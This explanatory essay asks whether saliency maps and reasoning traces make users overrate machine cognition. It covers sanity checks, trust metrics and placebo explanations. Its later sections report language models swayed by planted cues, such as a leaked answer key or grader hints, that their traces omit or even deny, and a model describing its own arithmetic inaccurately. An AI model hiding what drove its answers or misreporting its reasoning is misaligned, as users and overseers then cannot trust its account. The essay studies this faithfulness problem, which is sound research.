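# Do Saliency Maps and Chain-of-Thought Traces Make People Overestimate How a Machine Thinks?

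## What do saliency maps and reasoning traces show, and what would an illusion about them be?

A saliency map uses a picture or highlighting to mark the parts of an input that most affected a model's output. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text a language model generates before its final answer. Companies and researchers show both to users as explanations of what an AI system did.

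People want such explanations because nobody writes down the rules by which a neural network labels a photograph or answers a legal question. The network learns them in training, as a very large set of numerical weights, and no one can explain a decision simply by reading the weights. The field of explainable AI tries to provide explanations that people can understand, and Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, call saliency maps its most common product. Reasoning traces have a different origin. Language models often do better on hard problems when they generate intermediate steps first, and these steps happen to read like an account of how the model reached its answer. Many researchers have treated them as one. Barez, Wu and colleagues, in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, reviewed 1,000 recent papers that use chains of thought and estimated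 that 244 treat the chain as a way of interpreting the model. Among the medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

### How a saliency map is made

The method textbooks still teach for making saliency maps comes from *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013). An image classifier computes a score for every class it can assign and picks the class with the highest score. Let S be the score for one class, say "dog". If S were just a weighted sum of the pixels, the size of each pixel's weight would measure how much that pixel matters. A real network is far from a weighted sum, but close to one particular image, a weighted sum approximates it. The weights in that approximation are the gradient of the score. For each input xᵢ, the weight is the partial derivative ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score changes when xᵢ changes slightly and every other input stays fixed. Backpropagation,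 which is also used to train the network, computes all these rates in a single pass. Simonyan and colleagues show the magnitude of each rate as brightness at the corresponding pixel, so a bright pixel is one where a small change would move the score a lot.

To see what this leaves out, suppose two models score an image with only three pixels, whose values are 2, 1 and 3.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
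| Formula for the score | x₁x₂ + 0.5x₃ | x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ + 2 |
| Score for this image | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Gradient | 1, 2, 0.5 | 1, −2, 0.5 |
| Saliency map | 1, 2, 0.5 | 1, 2, 0.5 |
| Score if the second pixel goes from 1 to 2 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Models A and B have the same score and the same map, with the second pixel brightest, but increasing that pixel's value raises model A's score and lowers model B's. Keeping the signs in the map would distinguish these two models, but it would not distinguish model A from another model, x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 2, which has the same score and signed gradient on this image. In that model, the second pixel's effect does not depend on the first, whereas in model A the second pixel has no effect when the first is zero. The map shows which pixels the output is sensitive to near this image, but it does not show the reason for that sensitivity.

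Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, compares two saliency maps for the same photograph of a dog. The map that supposedly shows the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the map for "transverse flute". She expects this to happen often, because saliency maps tend to highlight edges regardless of the class. Researchers who demonstrate a method usually print only the map for the correct class, so readers can't see whether the map for a wrong class looks the same.

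Later methods differ more in how they compute the map than in the kind of output they produce. Grad-CAM, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes it, works on the feature maps of a late layer in the network instead of raw pixels. It averages the gradients over each feature map to get one weight per map, adds up the weighted maps and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarser heatmap. *RISE* (2018) introduced a method that needs no gradients or other access to the network's internals and estimates each pixel's importance from random samples of the input. At best, a saliency map helps show what a network has learned to do, not how its internal mechanisms do it, a distinction that *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) makes.

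Saliency maps do carry information. Simonyan and colleagues used theirs to locate objects in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, although their network's training data contained no object positions. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the fully supervised winner. Someone who concludes from a decent map that the score depends on a certain region may well have good grounds.

### What a reasoning trace is, and what users see of it

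A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, choosing each token based on all the text so far. Reasoning models first generate intermediate text, which then conditions the answer. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, describe the practical purpose of this text as extra computational space. Barez and colleagues give the example of a right triangle whose short sides measure 5 cm and 12 cm. Prompted for the perimeter, a model generates a line about needing the third side, applies the Pythagorean theorem to get 25 + 144 = 169 and hence 13 cm, and then adds 5, 12 and 13 to reach 30 cm. The last step can use "13 cm" because it is already in the text.

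Unlike a saliency map, which is made after the decision and has no effect on it, a trace can help produce the answer. Barez and colleagues call a trace causal if changing or removing its steps would change the answer, but they note that a causal trace may still leave out other things that drove the answer. For example, if someone adds the false line "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm" to the triangle prompt, a model may copy the 32 into its last step without mentioning where it came from.

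Most users of commercial systems never see the full trace. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, the developer documentation for its Claude models, no setting returns the raw text. Developers get a summary or, by default on the recent models, an empty field. OpenAI also hides the raw tokens and provides a summary on request, according to *Reasoning models*, its guide written for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, do return the raw trace, as the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains. Some products show less than a summary, such as the brief status labels "planning" or "evaluating" that Lack and colleagues mention.

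People can easily underrate the difference between a reasoning trace and its summary. At Anthropic, a different model writes the summary, and the model that answers never receives it, so the summary cannot have influenced the answer. Any causal connection between the summary and the answer depends on the trace. In an example from OpenAI's guide, the model is asked for the capital of France. The summary, written in the first person, describes considering whether to add a hint of the city's charm, and the answer that follows is a single sentence that just names Paris.

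A post-hoc explanation, by contrast, is a justification that the model produces after the answer, usually because a user has asked why. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the model generates this text in another run, with no privileged access to the weights and activations behind the first answer, so the text is an output like any other. He calls these texts "exoplanations". His best example is the New York lawyers who filed a brief full of invented citations. One of them had checked a case by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it was.

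Sarkar claims that the explanation could not reflect the earlier computation even by luck of design. This is probably too strong, since the model can still use the earlier text, and internal results computed from it, when it generates the explanation. The practical warning still holds, though it applies less clearly to a trace, which precedes the answer and may shape it. But a trace, a summary and a justification written afterwards look much alike on a screen, so a user has little basis for telling them apart.

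### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. Although they refer to the model's "reasoning process", their definition of faithfulness applies to any computation, whether or not it counts as thinking.

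The sum 36 + 59 shows the two coming apart. Barez and colleagues report work by Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the internal features with which Claude 3.5 Haiku adds these numbers. Some of the features did ordinary addition. Others worked like a lookup table for rough sums, on the pattern of something near 36 plus something near 60. When the researchers asked how the model had got its answer, the reply described adding digit by digit and carrying, the way children learn it at school. Nobody would find that account odd, and it omits the lookup features completely. (Strictly, it is a post-hoc explanation, though Barez and colleagues list it among the failures of chain of thought.)

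Barez and colleagues use "faithful" in a second sense, which can be confusing. They call a trace faithful only if it reflects the model's decision process and its reasoning is also correct. Jacovi and Goldberg's narrower sense suits questions about users better, because a user learns something true about a model from an explanation that accurately describes the faulty reasoning behind its mistake.

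Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a strictly faithful explanation will probably never be found, and they suggest asking whether a method is faithful enough for a given task. They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by looking at an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check it would not need it. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests. These tests rest on different assumptions, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) observes that they can give different results depending on the task and the model. Users don't have these tests and can judge only how plausible an explanation seems, which may mislead them.

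### Three beliefs, and when one of them is an illusion

"I understand this model" is partly a belief about oneself. An obvious way to test it is to have people predict what the model will do, and compare those who saw an explanation with those who did not. Yang and colleagues did this with 89 images, of which the classifier had labelled only 30 (34%) correctly. People without maps expected the classifier to give the correct label in 73% of trials. This gap fits the researchers' idea that people start by projecting their own judgement onto the machine, but it does not measure how much people overrate AI in general, because the researchers deliberately chose many images that the classifier got wrong. With maps, participants predicted the classifier's mistakes better and its correct answers slightly worse. In this study, the explanations partly corrected a belief that people already held.

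The claim "This is how it reached the answer" is about what the model computed on one occasion. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) tests this kind of claim directly. Eighty participants read reasoning traces and answered 50 questions each. For each question, they chose which of four earlier steps would, if removed, have led the model to a different later step. The correct answers were based on the actual dependencies between the model's steps, so a participant could find a trace easy to follow and still score badly.

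"It thinks as I do" is a belief about what kind of thing the machine is, and researchers can study it by asking people which mental capacities they ascribe to the machine. Traces strongly encourage this belief. Lack and colleagues point to their reflective, first-person wording, which states an assumption, then reconsiders and revises it. Beliefs and intentions are also the categories most readily available to people when non-human behaviour is complex or ambiguous, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026).

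A person can hold any of these without the others. A radiologist may accept a heatmap as the true account of why a program flagged a scan without believing that the program thinks. Most people believe that a chess grandmaster thinks, while admitting that they have no idea how she found a move. An office worker may predict quite reliably what a spam filter will do without having any view on how it handled a particular message. Reliance is also separate. Lack and colleagues remark that humans think, but that one would not ask many of them to calculate a drug dose.

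In this section, an "illusion of machine cognition" is a belief about how a system reasons or understands that is caused or strengthened by the system's explanation, even though the explanation is poor evidence for it. The effect is measured against what similar people believe without the explanation. Such a belief can be true, just as someone who reads the time off a stopped clock may happen to be right but has no grounds for the belief. A machine might reason in some full sense, but a user's conviction that it does would still be illusory if it rested on phrases the model would have generated whether or not it reasoned. The definition therefore doesn't depend on the disputed premise, adopted by Lack and colleagues, that generative models reproduce linguistic patterns and do not understand meaning.

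The same explanation can justify one belief and produce an illusion about another. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when its output is wrong. Users do better with this system because the nicer-looking highlights accompany the correct answers. The highlights give users good reason to think an answer is probably right, but no reason to think the highlighted words led the system to that answer.

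Research on users can therefore make some progress without first establishing whether the explanations are faithful. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) treats traces as interface artifacts and examines how they affect people's performance and self-assessment, regardless of what the model computed. This leaves the second condition open for beliefs about how the model reached its answer, and only evidence about the model can settle it.

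Studies measure parts of the "illusion of machine cognition" under other names, since the term is not established. Sarkar's "illusion of explanation" is a similar term. Psychologists use "illusion of explanatory depth" for people's tendency to think they understand a mechanism until they have to explain it. Experiments with AI measure how well people predict a model's behavior, how often they accept its wrong answers, how far their confidence exceeds their score, or how much of a mind they attribute to it. A result on one of these measures does not establish a result on the others.

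## How can an experiment tell an illusion from a justified belief?

Questionnaires can show whether an explanation strengthened a belief. To find out whether the explanation justified that belief, the experimenter has to check the belief against something other than the participant's opinion, such as the model's behavior on new cases or the participant's accuracy.

### Claiming to understand and being able to predict

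The cheapest way to measure understanding is to ask. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 user studies of explanations. Many had participants rate statements such as "I understand this decision algorithm". The survey calls this subjective understanding and separates it from objective understanding, which researchers measure with a task that participants can fail. A prominent one is forward simulation, in which participants see a new input and predict the model's output:

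simulation accuracy = predictions that match the model's output ÷ all predictions

A prediction counts as correct here if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. For example, a participant who expects a classifier to mistake a husky for a wolf scores a point if the classifier makes that mistake.

This score is easy to misread when the model is accurate. If a classifier is right 95% of the time, someone who knows nothing about it but can recognise dogs will score about 95% by assuming it is right. Yang and colleagues avoided this by choosing mostly images that their classifier got wrong. Other researchers use failure prediction, which counts only the cases where the model is wrong.

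Rong and colleagues list further tasks, in which participants name the features a model uses, change an input until the output changes, or say whether raising one feature would raise the score. The last task would distinguish the two three-pixel models with identical saliency maps. In an experiment by Arora and colleagues, included in the survey, asking participants to manipulate the input revealed differences that forward simulation had missed. A null result on one task is therefore weak evidence that people learned nothing.

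### Rating trust and acting on it

Trust has the same two sides. Researchers can ask for a rating, or they can observe how often people go along with the system:

agreement rate = AI answers accepted ÷ all AI answers

Reported and observed trust often correlate only weakly, according to Rong and colleagues. In one medical study they cite, explanations raised observed trust but had no significant effect on reported trust. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, people who reported more trust followed the AI's recommendations more often. Their trust was much less closely related to whether they used its explanations to reach a decision, with a correlation of 0.26, so trust ratings accounted for about 7% of the variation. People with less trust turned to the underlying evidence more often, and one participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it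 claimed".

Behaviour also depends on the situation. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) measured trust through reliance and tested counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for the output to change. Explanations that gave an interval of values increased reliance compared with no explanation when participants could see all the features, but not when the experimenters hid key features.

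An agreement rate doesn't show whether people were right to agree. Someone who accepts 70% of the answers may have caught every error or none of them.

### Accepting right answers and accepting wrong ones

The remedy is to split the agreement rate in two:

acceptance of right answers = right answers accepted ÷ all right answers

acceptance of wrong answers = wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers

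A high value on the second is overreliance. A low value on the first is the opposite fault, which Rong and colleagues call undertrust. Many researchers would prefer a single figure, and Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, introduced one in a study of reasoning traces:

false trust = wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted

The ratio is useful to someone who has just accepted an answer and wonders how likely it is to be wrong, but it can be badly misleading as a measure of how an explanation affects people. Suppose an AI gives 100 right and 100 wrong answers, and users judge all of them, first without an explanation and then with one.

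| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 | 80 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50 | 60 |
| False trust | 50 ÷ 110 = 45.5% | 60 ÷ 140 = 42.9% |
| Correct judgements | 110 of 200 (55%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

False trust falls even though users accept 10 more wrong answers with the explanation, because they also accept 20 more right ones, which enlarges the denominator. Users also judge more answers correctly, and the gap between their acceptance of right and wrong answers grows from 10 to 20 percentage points. But if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice as much harm as accepting a right one does good, they would have been better off without the explanation. This could easily be true for drug doses, but probably isn't for film recommendations.

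The false-trust ratio can also stay the same when behaviour changes. If the explanation had raised both numbers by a fifth, to 72 right answers accepted and 60 wrong ones, false trust would have remained at 45.5%, even though users would have accepted the same ten additional errors. The ratio also depends on how accurate the AI is. If the users with the explanation, who accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, had an AI that was right in 180 cases out of 200, they would accept 144 right answers and 12 wrong ones. False trust would drop from 42.9% to 7.7%, though they would be no better at spotting an error. A false-trust figure is therefore hard to interpret without the two acceptance rates, which Palod and colleagues report.

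### Confidence in one's own answers

So far the participant has judged the AI. In many experiments the participant answers the questions, with the AI's help, and says how confident she is in each answer. Imagine one who answers ten questions, gets six right and gives these confidence ratings, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
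| Confidence (c) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Right = 1, wrong = 0 (y) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (c − y)² | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.36 |

Calibration bias is mean confidence minus accuracy. Hers is 0.78 − 0.60 = 0.18, so she is overconfident by 18 percentage points. A negative value would mean underconfidence.

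The Brier score is the mean of the squared errors in the last row, (1/n) Σ(cᵢ − yᵢ)², and lower scores are better. Her score is 2.58 ÷ 10 = 0.258, slightly worse than the 0.25 of a person who answers "50%" every time. Her four wrong answers account for 2.30 of the 2.58, and question 7, where she was almost certain and wrong, adds the most.

The type-2 ROC area measures how well her confidence separates her right answers from her wrong ones. ("Type 2" refers to judgements about one's own answers.) It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Her six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs. The right answer has the higher rating in 12 pairs and ties in 6, so the area is (12 + 3) ÷ 24 = 0.625, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. A cruder measure is the confidence gap, which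 is the mean confidence on right answers minus the mean on wrong ones. Hers is 0.80 − 0.75 = 0.05.

A person can do well on bias and badly on separation, or the reverse. If the participant lowered every rating by 0.18, her bias would fall to zero, but her ROC area would still be 0.625. Someone else who also got six right and answered "60%" every time would have no bias but an ROC area of 0.5, because identical ratings can't separate the six right answers from the four wrong ones. The Brier score combines both abilities, so it is a fair overall measure but a poor way to tell which one a person lacks.

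Ten questions are also too few to measure one person precisely. If our participant had answered question 7 correctly, her bias would have been 0.08 and her ROC area 0.81. Fernandes and colleagues computed all four measures from ten-question tests of reasoning traces, but left out meta-d′, a more elaborate measure of sensitivity, because it needs far more questions per person. They also dropped one participant from the ROC analysis because that person had no wrong answers to compare with the right ones. Averages across the almost 190 people in each group are much steadier than any one person's score.

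Some studies instead ask participants once, at the end, how many answers they got right, and measure overestimation as that estimate minus the actual number. On either measure, a group that saw explanations may be overconfident simply because people usually are on that kind of test. The effect of the explanations is the difference between that group's bias and the bias of a group that saw none. Experimenters should also check whether confidence or accuracy changed, because bias rises when confidence goes up, but also when accuracy goes down and confidence stays the same.

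### Ascribing a mind

No answer key exists for the belief that a machine thinks, so researchers compare ratings. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 Americans rate 14 AI systems and 12 other entities, with each person seeing 13 of the 26. Two questions measured agency: how far the entity can "make plans and work towards goals", and how far it can exercise self-control. Two more measured experience, by asking about physical or emotional pain and pleasure. Participants answered from 0 to 100, and each score was a plain average:

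agency = (planning + self-control) ÷ 2

experience = (pain + pleasure) ÷ 2

Answers within each pair were consistent (Cronbach's alpha, which has a maximum of 1, was 0.83 for agency and 0.97 for experience). Comparing ChatGPT with the other entities makes the scores easier to interpret. A score of 10 out of 100 for experience is hard to interpret on its own, but participants rated ChatGPT about as capable of pleasure and pain as a rock.

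Although a scale like this is said to measure "mind attribution", none of its four questions asks whether the system reasons or understands, which is what a reasoning trace would most obviously lead people to believe. Rival theories divide perceived minds into one, three or five dimensions, so researchers can find increased mind attribution in two experiments that measured quite different things. Ladak and colleagues also cite a study by Jacobs and colleagues in which people rated ChatGPT higher on both agency and experience after seeing three short prompts with its replies. Ordinary output can evidently raise these ratings, so an experiment on traces has to subtract that effect.

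### What the groups must have in common

The subtraction needs a group that sees the same answers without the explanation. Rong and colleagues recommend including such a group because many studies only compare one explanation with another. In those studies, one explanation can come out ahead even if it is no better than having none.

Everything else should be the same for both groups, including the model and its answers. This is hard to arrange with reasoning traces because companies hide them. Fernandes and colleagues used GPT-5 for the people who saw only answers or summaries, but had to use the open model gpt-oss-20b for those who saw full traces. They selected questions on which both models performed equally, but the replies still came from different models, and the full-trace group had to press a button to see the final answer. If that group does worse, the trace may not be the only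 cause.

Explanations can also contain extra facts. In Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, a language model wrote accounts of forecasts of household electricity use, and its prompt included figures on the forecasting model's past errors. A reader with the account might beat a reader without it just by having learned those figures. The researchers therefore compared the account only with a condition that already supplied the same figures and feature scores as data. (Language models stood in for human readers in these experiments, so only the design carries over to people.)

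The experimenter must know which of the AI's answers are wrong and include enough wrong ones. Palod and colleagues made half of the answers wrong because users who accept everything from a nearly perfect AI look as if they judge well. A real assistant may be wrong far less often. Participants who notice frequent errors may become suspicious, and the experiment would then underestimate how many wrong answers people accept in daily use.

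### Explanations that explain nothing

With these controls in place, a difference between the groups still has two possible causes. People may respond to the content of the explanation, or to the fact that they got one. Medical researchers handle the same problem with a placebo. Langer and colleagues (1978) studied a version of it by having a researcher ask 120 library users to let her go first at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said she had to make copies, which is no reason to go first.

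Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried this with a nutrition app. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, planned meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose 4 to 6 kg and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got placebic ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten read that the app used the details to work out calorie needs and nutritional values, and also saw how certain a recommendation was.

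| Participants out of 10 who | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| felt they had understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Empty explanations apparently raised trust and the feeling of understanding about as much as real ones. Eiband and colleagues had ten people in each group and reported only counts, without a significance test. Fisher's exact test, which suits such small numbers, gives p ≈ 0.005 for the difference in trust (2 of 10 versus 9 of 10) and p ≈ 0.09 for the salads, so the evidence on behaviour is much weaker.

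The placebo also contained a promise that people would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The reason explains nothing, but the promise is meaningful, and the group without explanations never read it. All four people who chose the salad after placebic explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother, so the promise alone may have persuaded them.

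Larger experiments have not found a uniform placebo effect. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) taught 189 people to choose the best age for claiming US Social Security. After each practice case, one group read a placebic message, such as that the optimal age brings the most benefits in the long run. A second group read useful advice, such as that a person with a long lifespan should file later, and a third read nothing. In a test without messages, the average error was 3.05 years after placebic messages, 2.52 after useful ones and 2.87 after none. People learned clearly more from the useful messages than from the placebic ones, yet the two groups' satisfaction with the AI agent differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale. This supports the suspicion that satisfaction is a poor guide to what people learned, though the experiment taught a task and did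 not test understanding of a model. Placebic messages did not make people significantly more satisfied with the practice than no messages did.

An unfaithful explanation can even make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked participants whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI's prediction in the group that saw a "bogus" explanation, meaning a plausible but unfaithful one, than in the group that saw no explanation.

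A good placebo explanation should look like a real one. One option is to use an explanation written for a different case, which has the same style and vocabulary but isn't relevant. This could work for electricity forecasts, where the explanations all draw on the same few features. It would fail for a legal puzzle, because anyone would notice that the trace was about another puzzle. The experimenter would instead need text that restates the question at length without arguing for the answer.

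If the real explanation and the placebo raise a belief equally, the content of the real one probably contributed little, and the belief looks like an illusion. If the real explanation raises it more, people are responding to the content, and the next step is to check whether that content is accurate.

### Why more trust can be an improvement

None of this makes a rise in trust an error. Suppose an explanation leads users to accept 80% of an AI's answers instead of 60%, right and wrong alike, so that it does nothing for their ability to spot mistakes. The number of correct judgements they make per 100 answers then depends on the AI:

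| Right answers per 100 | Correct judgements when users accept 60% | Correct judgements when users accept 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 58 | 74 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 46 | 38 |

Users trusted the best AI too little at first, so persuasion alone helped them. They would still be under an illusion if they thought the explanation had shown them which answers to accept. With the worst AI, the same persuasion led them to make eight fewer correct judgements. The nutrition app fits none of these rows. It was a mock-up that calculated nothing, so its recommendations had no measured accuracy, and there is no way to tell whether the 9 people who trusted it, up from 2, trusted it too much. The placebo comparison does give a reason to think their trust was poorly founded.

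## How closely do these explanations match what the model computes?

A placebo comparison can show that people's trust in an explanation was poorly founded, but not whether the explanation accurately describes what the model did. Nobody can judge that by reading the explanation, so researchers change something, such as the network's weights or the wording of a question, and check whether the explanation changes as it should.

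### Scrambling the network behind a saliency map

Everything a network has learned is in its weights. If someone replaces them with random numbers, the network can no longer tell a bird from a bus, so a map that explained its decisions ought to change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

1. Compute the saliency map for a photograph with the trained network.
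2. Replace the weights of the top layer, the one nearest the output, with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and carry on until no learned weights remain.
4. Compare each new map with the original.

For Inception v3, a large classifier of everyday photographs, this took 17 rounds. The researchers compared the maps by eye and with several similarity measures, including Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels have the same order of importance in both maps and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated.

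Plain gradient maps, the kind Simonyan and colleagues introduced, changed when the weights did, and so did Grad-CAM's heatmaps. Guided Backpropagation failed the test because its maps stayed the same however many weights the researchers changed. It also computes a gradient, but sets negative values to zero on the way back through the network, which makes the pictures cleaner. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a Guided Backpropagation map, failed in the same way.

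Adebayo and colleagues also ran a test that randomises the training labels instead of the weights. They shuffled the labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7, and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. Such a network does no better than chance on new pictures. If its maps looked the same as those from a network trained on the correct labels, they would explain nothing about how pictures relate to their labels. On handwritten digits, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided Backpropagation's maps changed somewhat, but still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. A person glancing at one would probably find nothing wrong with it.

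### Why a map of a ruined network can look right

Two other popular methods are "gradient × input", which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients, which does something similar using gradients from many points between a blank image and the real one. People could still make out the bird in both kinds of map after several rounds of randomisation. But when positive and negative values were kept apart, the maps' rank correlation with the originals had dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

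In a made-up example, an image has four pixels. The first two are black background and the last two belong to a white digit.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient, trained network | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Gradient, random network | −0.5 | 0.7 | −0.7 | 0.5 |
| Map, trained network | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Map, random network | 0 | 0 | −0.7 | 0.5 |

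Every effect has the opposite direction in the two networks. But the background pixels are zero, so multiplying by them makes the background zero in both maps. If the display shows only the size of each value, both maps show a bright digit on black, and the viewer mostly sees the original picture.

Plain gradient maps can also show outlines that a network wasn't trained to find. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a very small network that slides one random 3 × 3 filter across a picture, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nearby filter positions gave a positive result. Across an even patch of sky, that pattern is the same everywhere, so the map is flat. The pattern changes where the sky meets a roof, so the map shows a line there. Something similar may happen in deeper networks, which would help explain why Rudin's husky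 and flute maps looked alike.

Adebayo and colleagues found that some saliency maps are strikingly similar to the output of edge detectors, image-processing tools that need neither a model nor training data. This creates a risk of confirmation bias, because most people expect a dog classifier to use the dog's outline.

### What the critics replied

The sanity checks have their own weakness, because nobody normally knows what the correct map looks like. According to *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), the results also depend on the pictures. If a photograph contains one object on a plain background, a trained network and a random one might both yield a map of that object because there is nothing else to highlight. The researchers therefore built pictures with two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape,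 so that the correct map was known. Plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label, and both gave visibly different maps for a random network. This evidence gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

This reply shows that Guided Backpropagation doesn't ignore the model altogether. It doesn't help someone looking at an ordinary photograph of one bird, because the trained network and the randomized one still give the same saliency map.

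Later tests mostly agree with the original results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified do respond to randomised weights, although the result depends on how the weights are randomised. Developers of new methods now run the check themselves. *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports that its maps differ more from the original as more layers are randomised. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between maps before and after randomisation for a newer type of image model, and says this suggests that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". That goes too far, because a method that coloured pixels by an arbitrary formula applied to the weights would also produce different maps, and they would explain nothing. Failing the check is good evidence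 against a method for the kind of image tested, but passing it is not enough to show that the method explains the model.

### Planting a cue and looking for it in the trace

With reasoning traces, researchers usually change the question. They put a multiple-choice question to the model once as it stands, then again with a cue added that points to a particular wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the answer switches to C, the cue presumably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it:

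acknowledgement rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the cue ÷ all switched answers

The hint test goes back to work by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that they slipped in cues, such as a pattern in the position of the right answers, which swayed the models' answers to hard reasoning questions but did not appear in the chains of thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the test to models trained to produce long traces. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The traces that left it out tended to be longer. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier cases in which the text even included the denial "I don't see any hints in this question", although the hint had influenced the answer.

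These figures are low, but Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that reasoning models mention cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models do.

Young ran a much larger version on 12 open-weight reasoning models, whose weights anyone can download. He used 300 exam questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond. The 41,832 runs tested six cues: the professor, a supposed earlier answer by the same model, a reordering of the options that always put the target first, a tag in the question's metadata, a remark about the automatic grader's expected answer, and an answer key supposedly obtained through unauthorised access. The five cues that add text changed the answer to the hinted option in 10,276 cases. Young then ran two classifiers on the traces.

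| Cue | Changed answers | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to keywords plus three other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supposed earlier answer | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| Professor | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Metadata tag | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| Grader | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Leaked answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All five | 10,276 | 69.7% | 82.6% |

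### Why the rate depends on the classifier

The two columns differ most for the professor cue because the classifiers count different things. The keyword search accepts any trace containing a phrase about what the professor thinks, and passes only the remaining traces to the three models. Claude Sonnet 4 had to judge whether the conclusion depended on the cue. For example, a trace might contain the professor's view, a statement that the model will reconsider the options, and a chemical reason for choosing C. The keyword search would count this as an acknowledgement because the trace mentions the professor, but a strict judge could reasonably conclude that the stated reason is the chemistry. Young did not compare either classifier with human labels, so we don't know which column is more accurate.

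DeepSeek-R1's acknowledgement rate was 74.8% in Young's study, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the gap may be due to his more explicit cues, a change in the model behind the service, and his judge's broader definition of acknowledgement. Among the models he tested, rates ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained very little of the variation.

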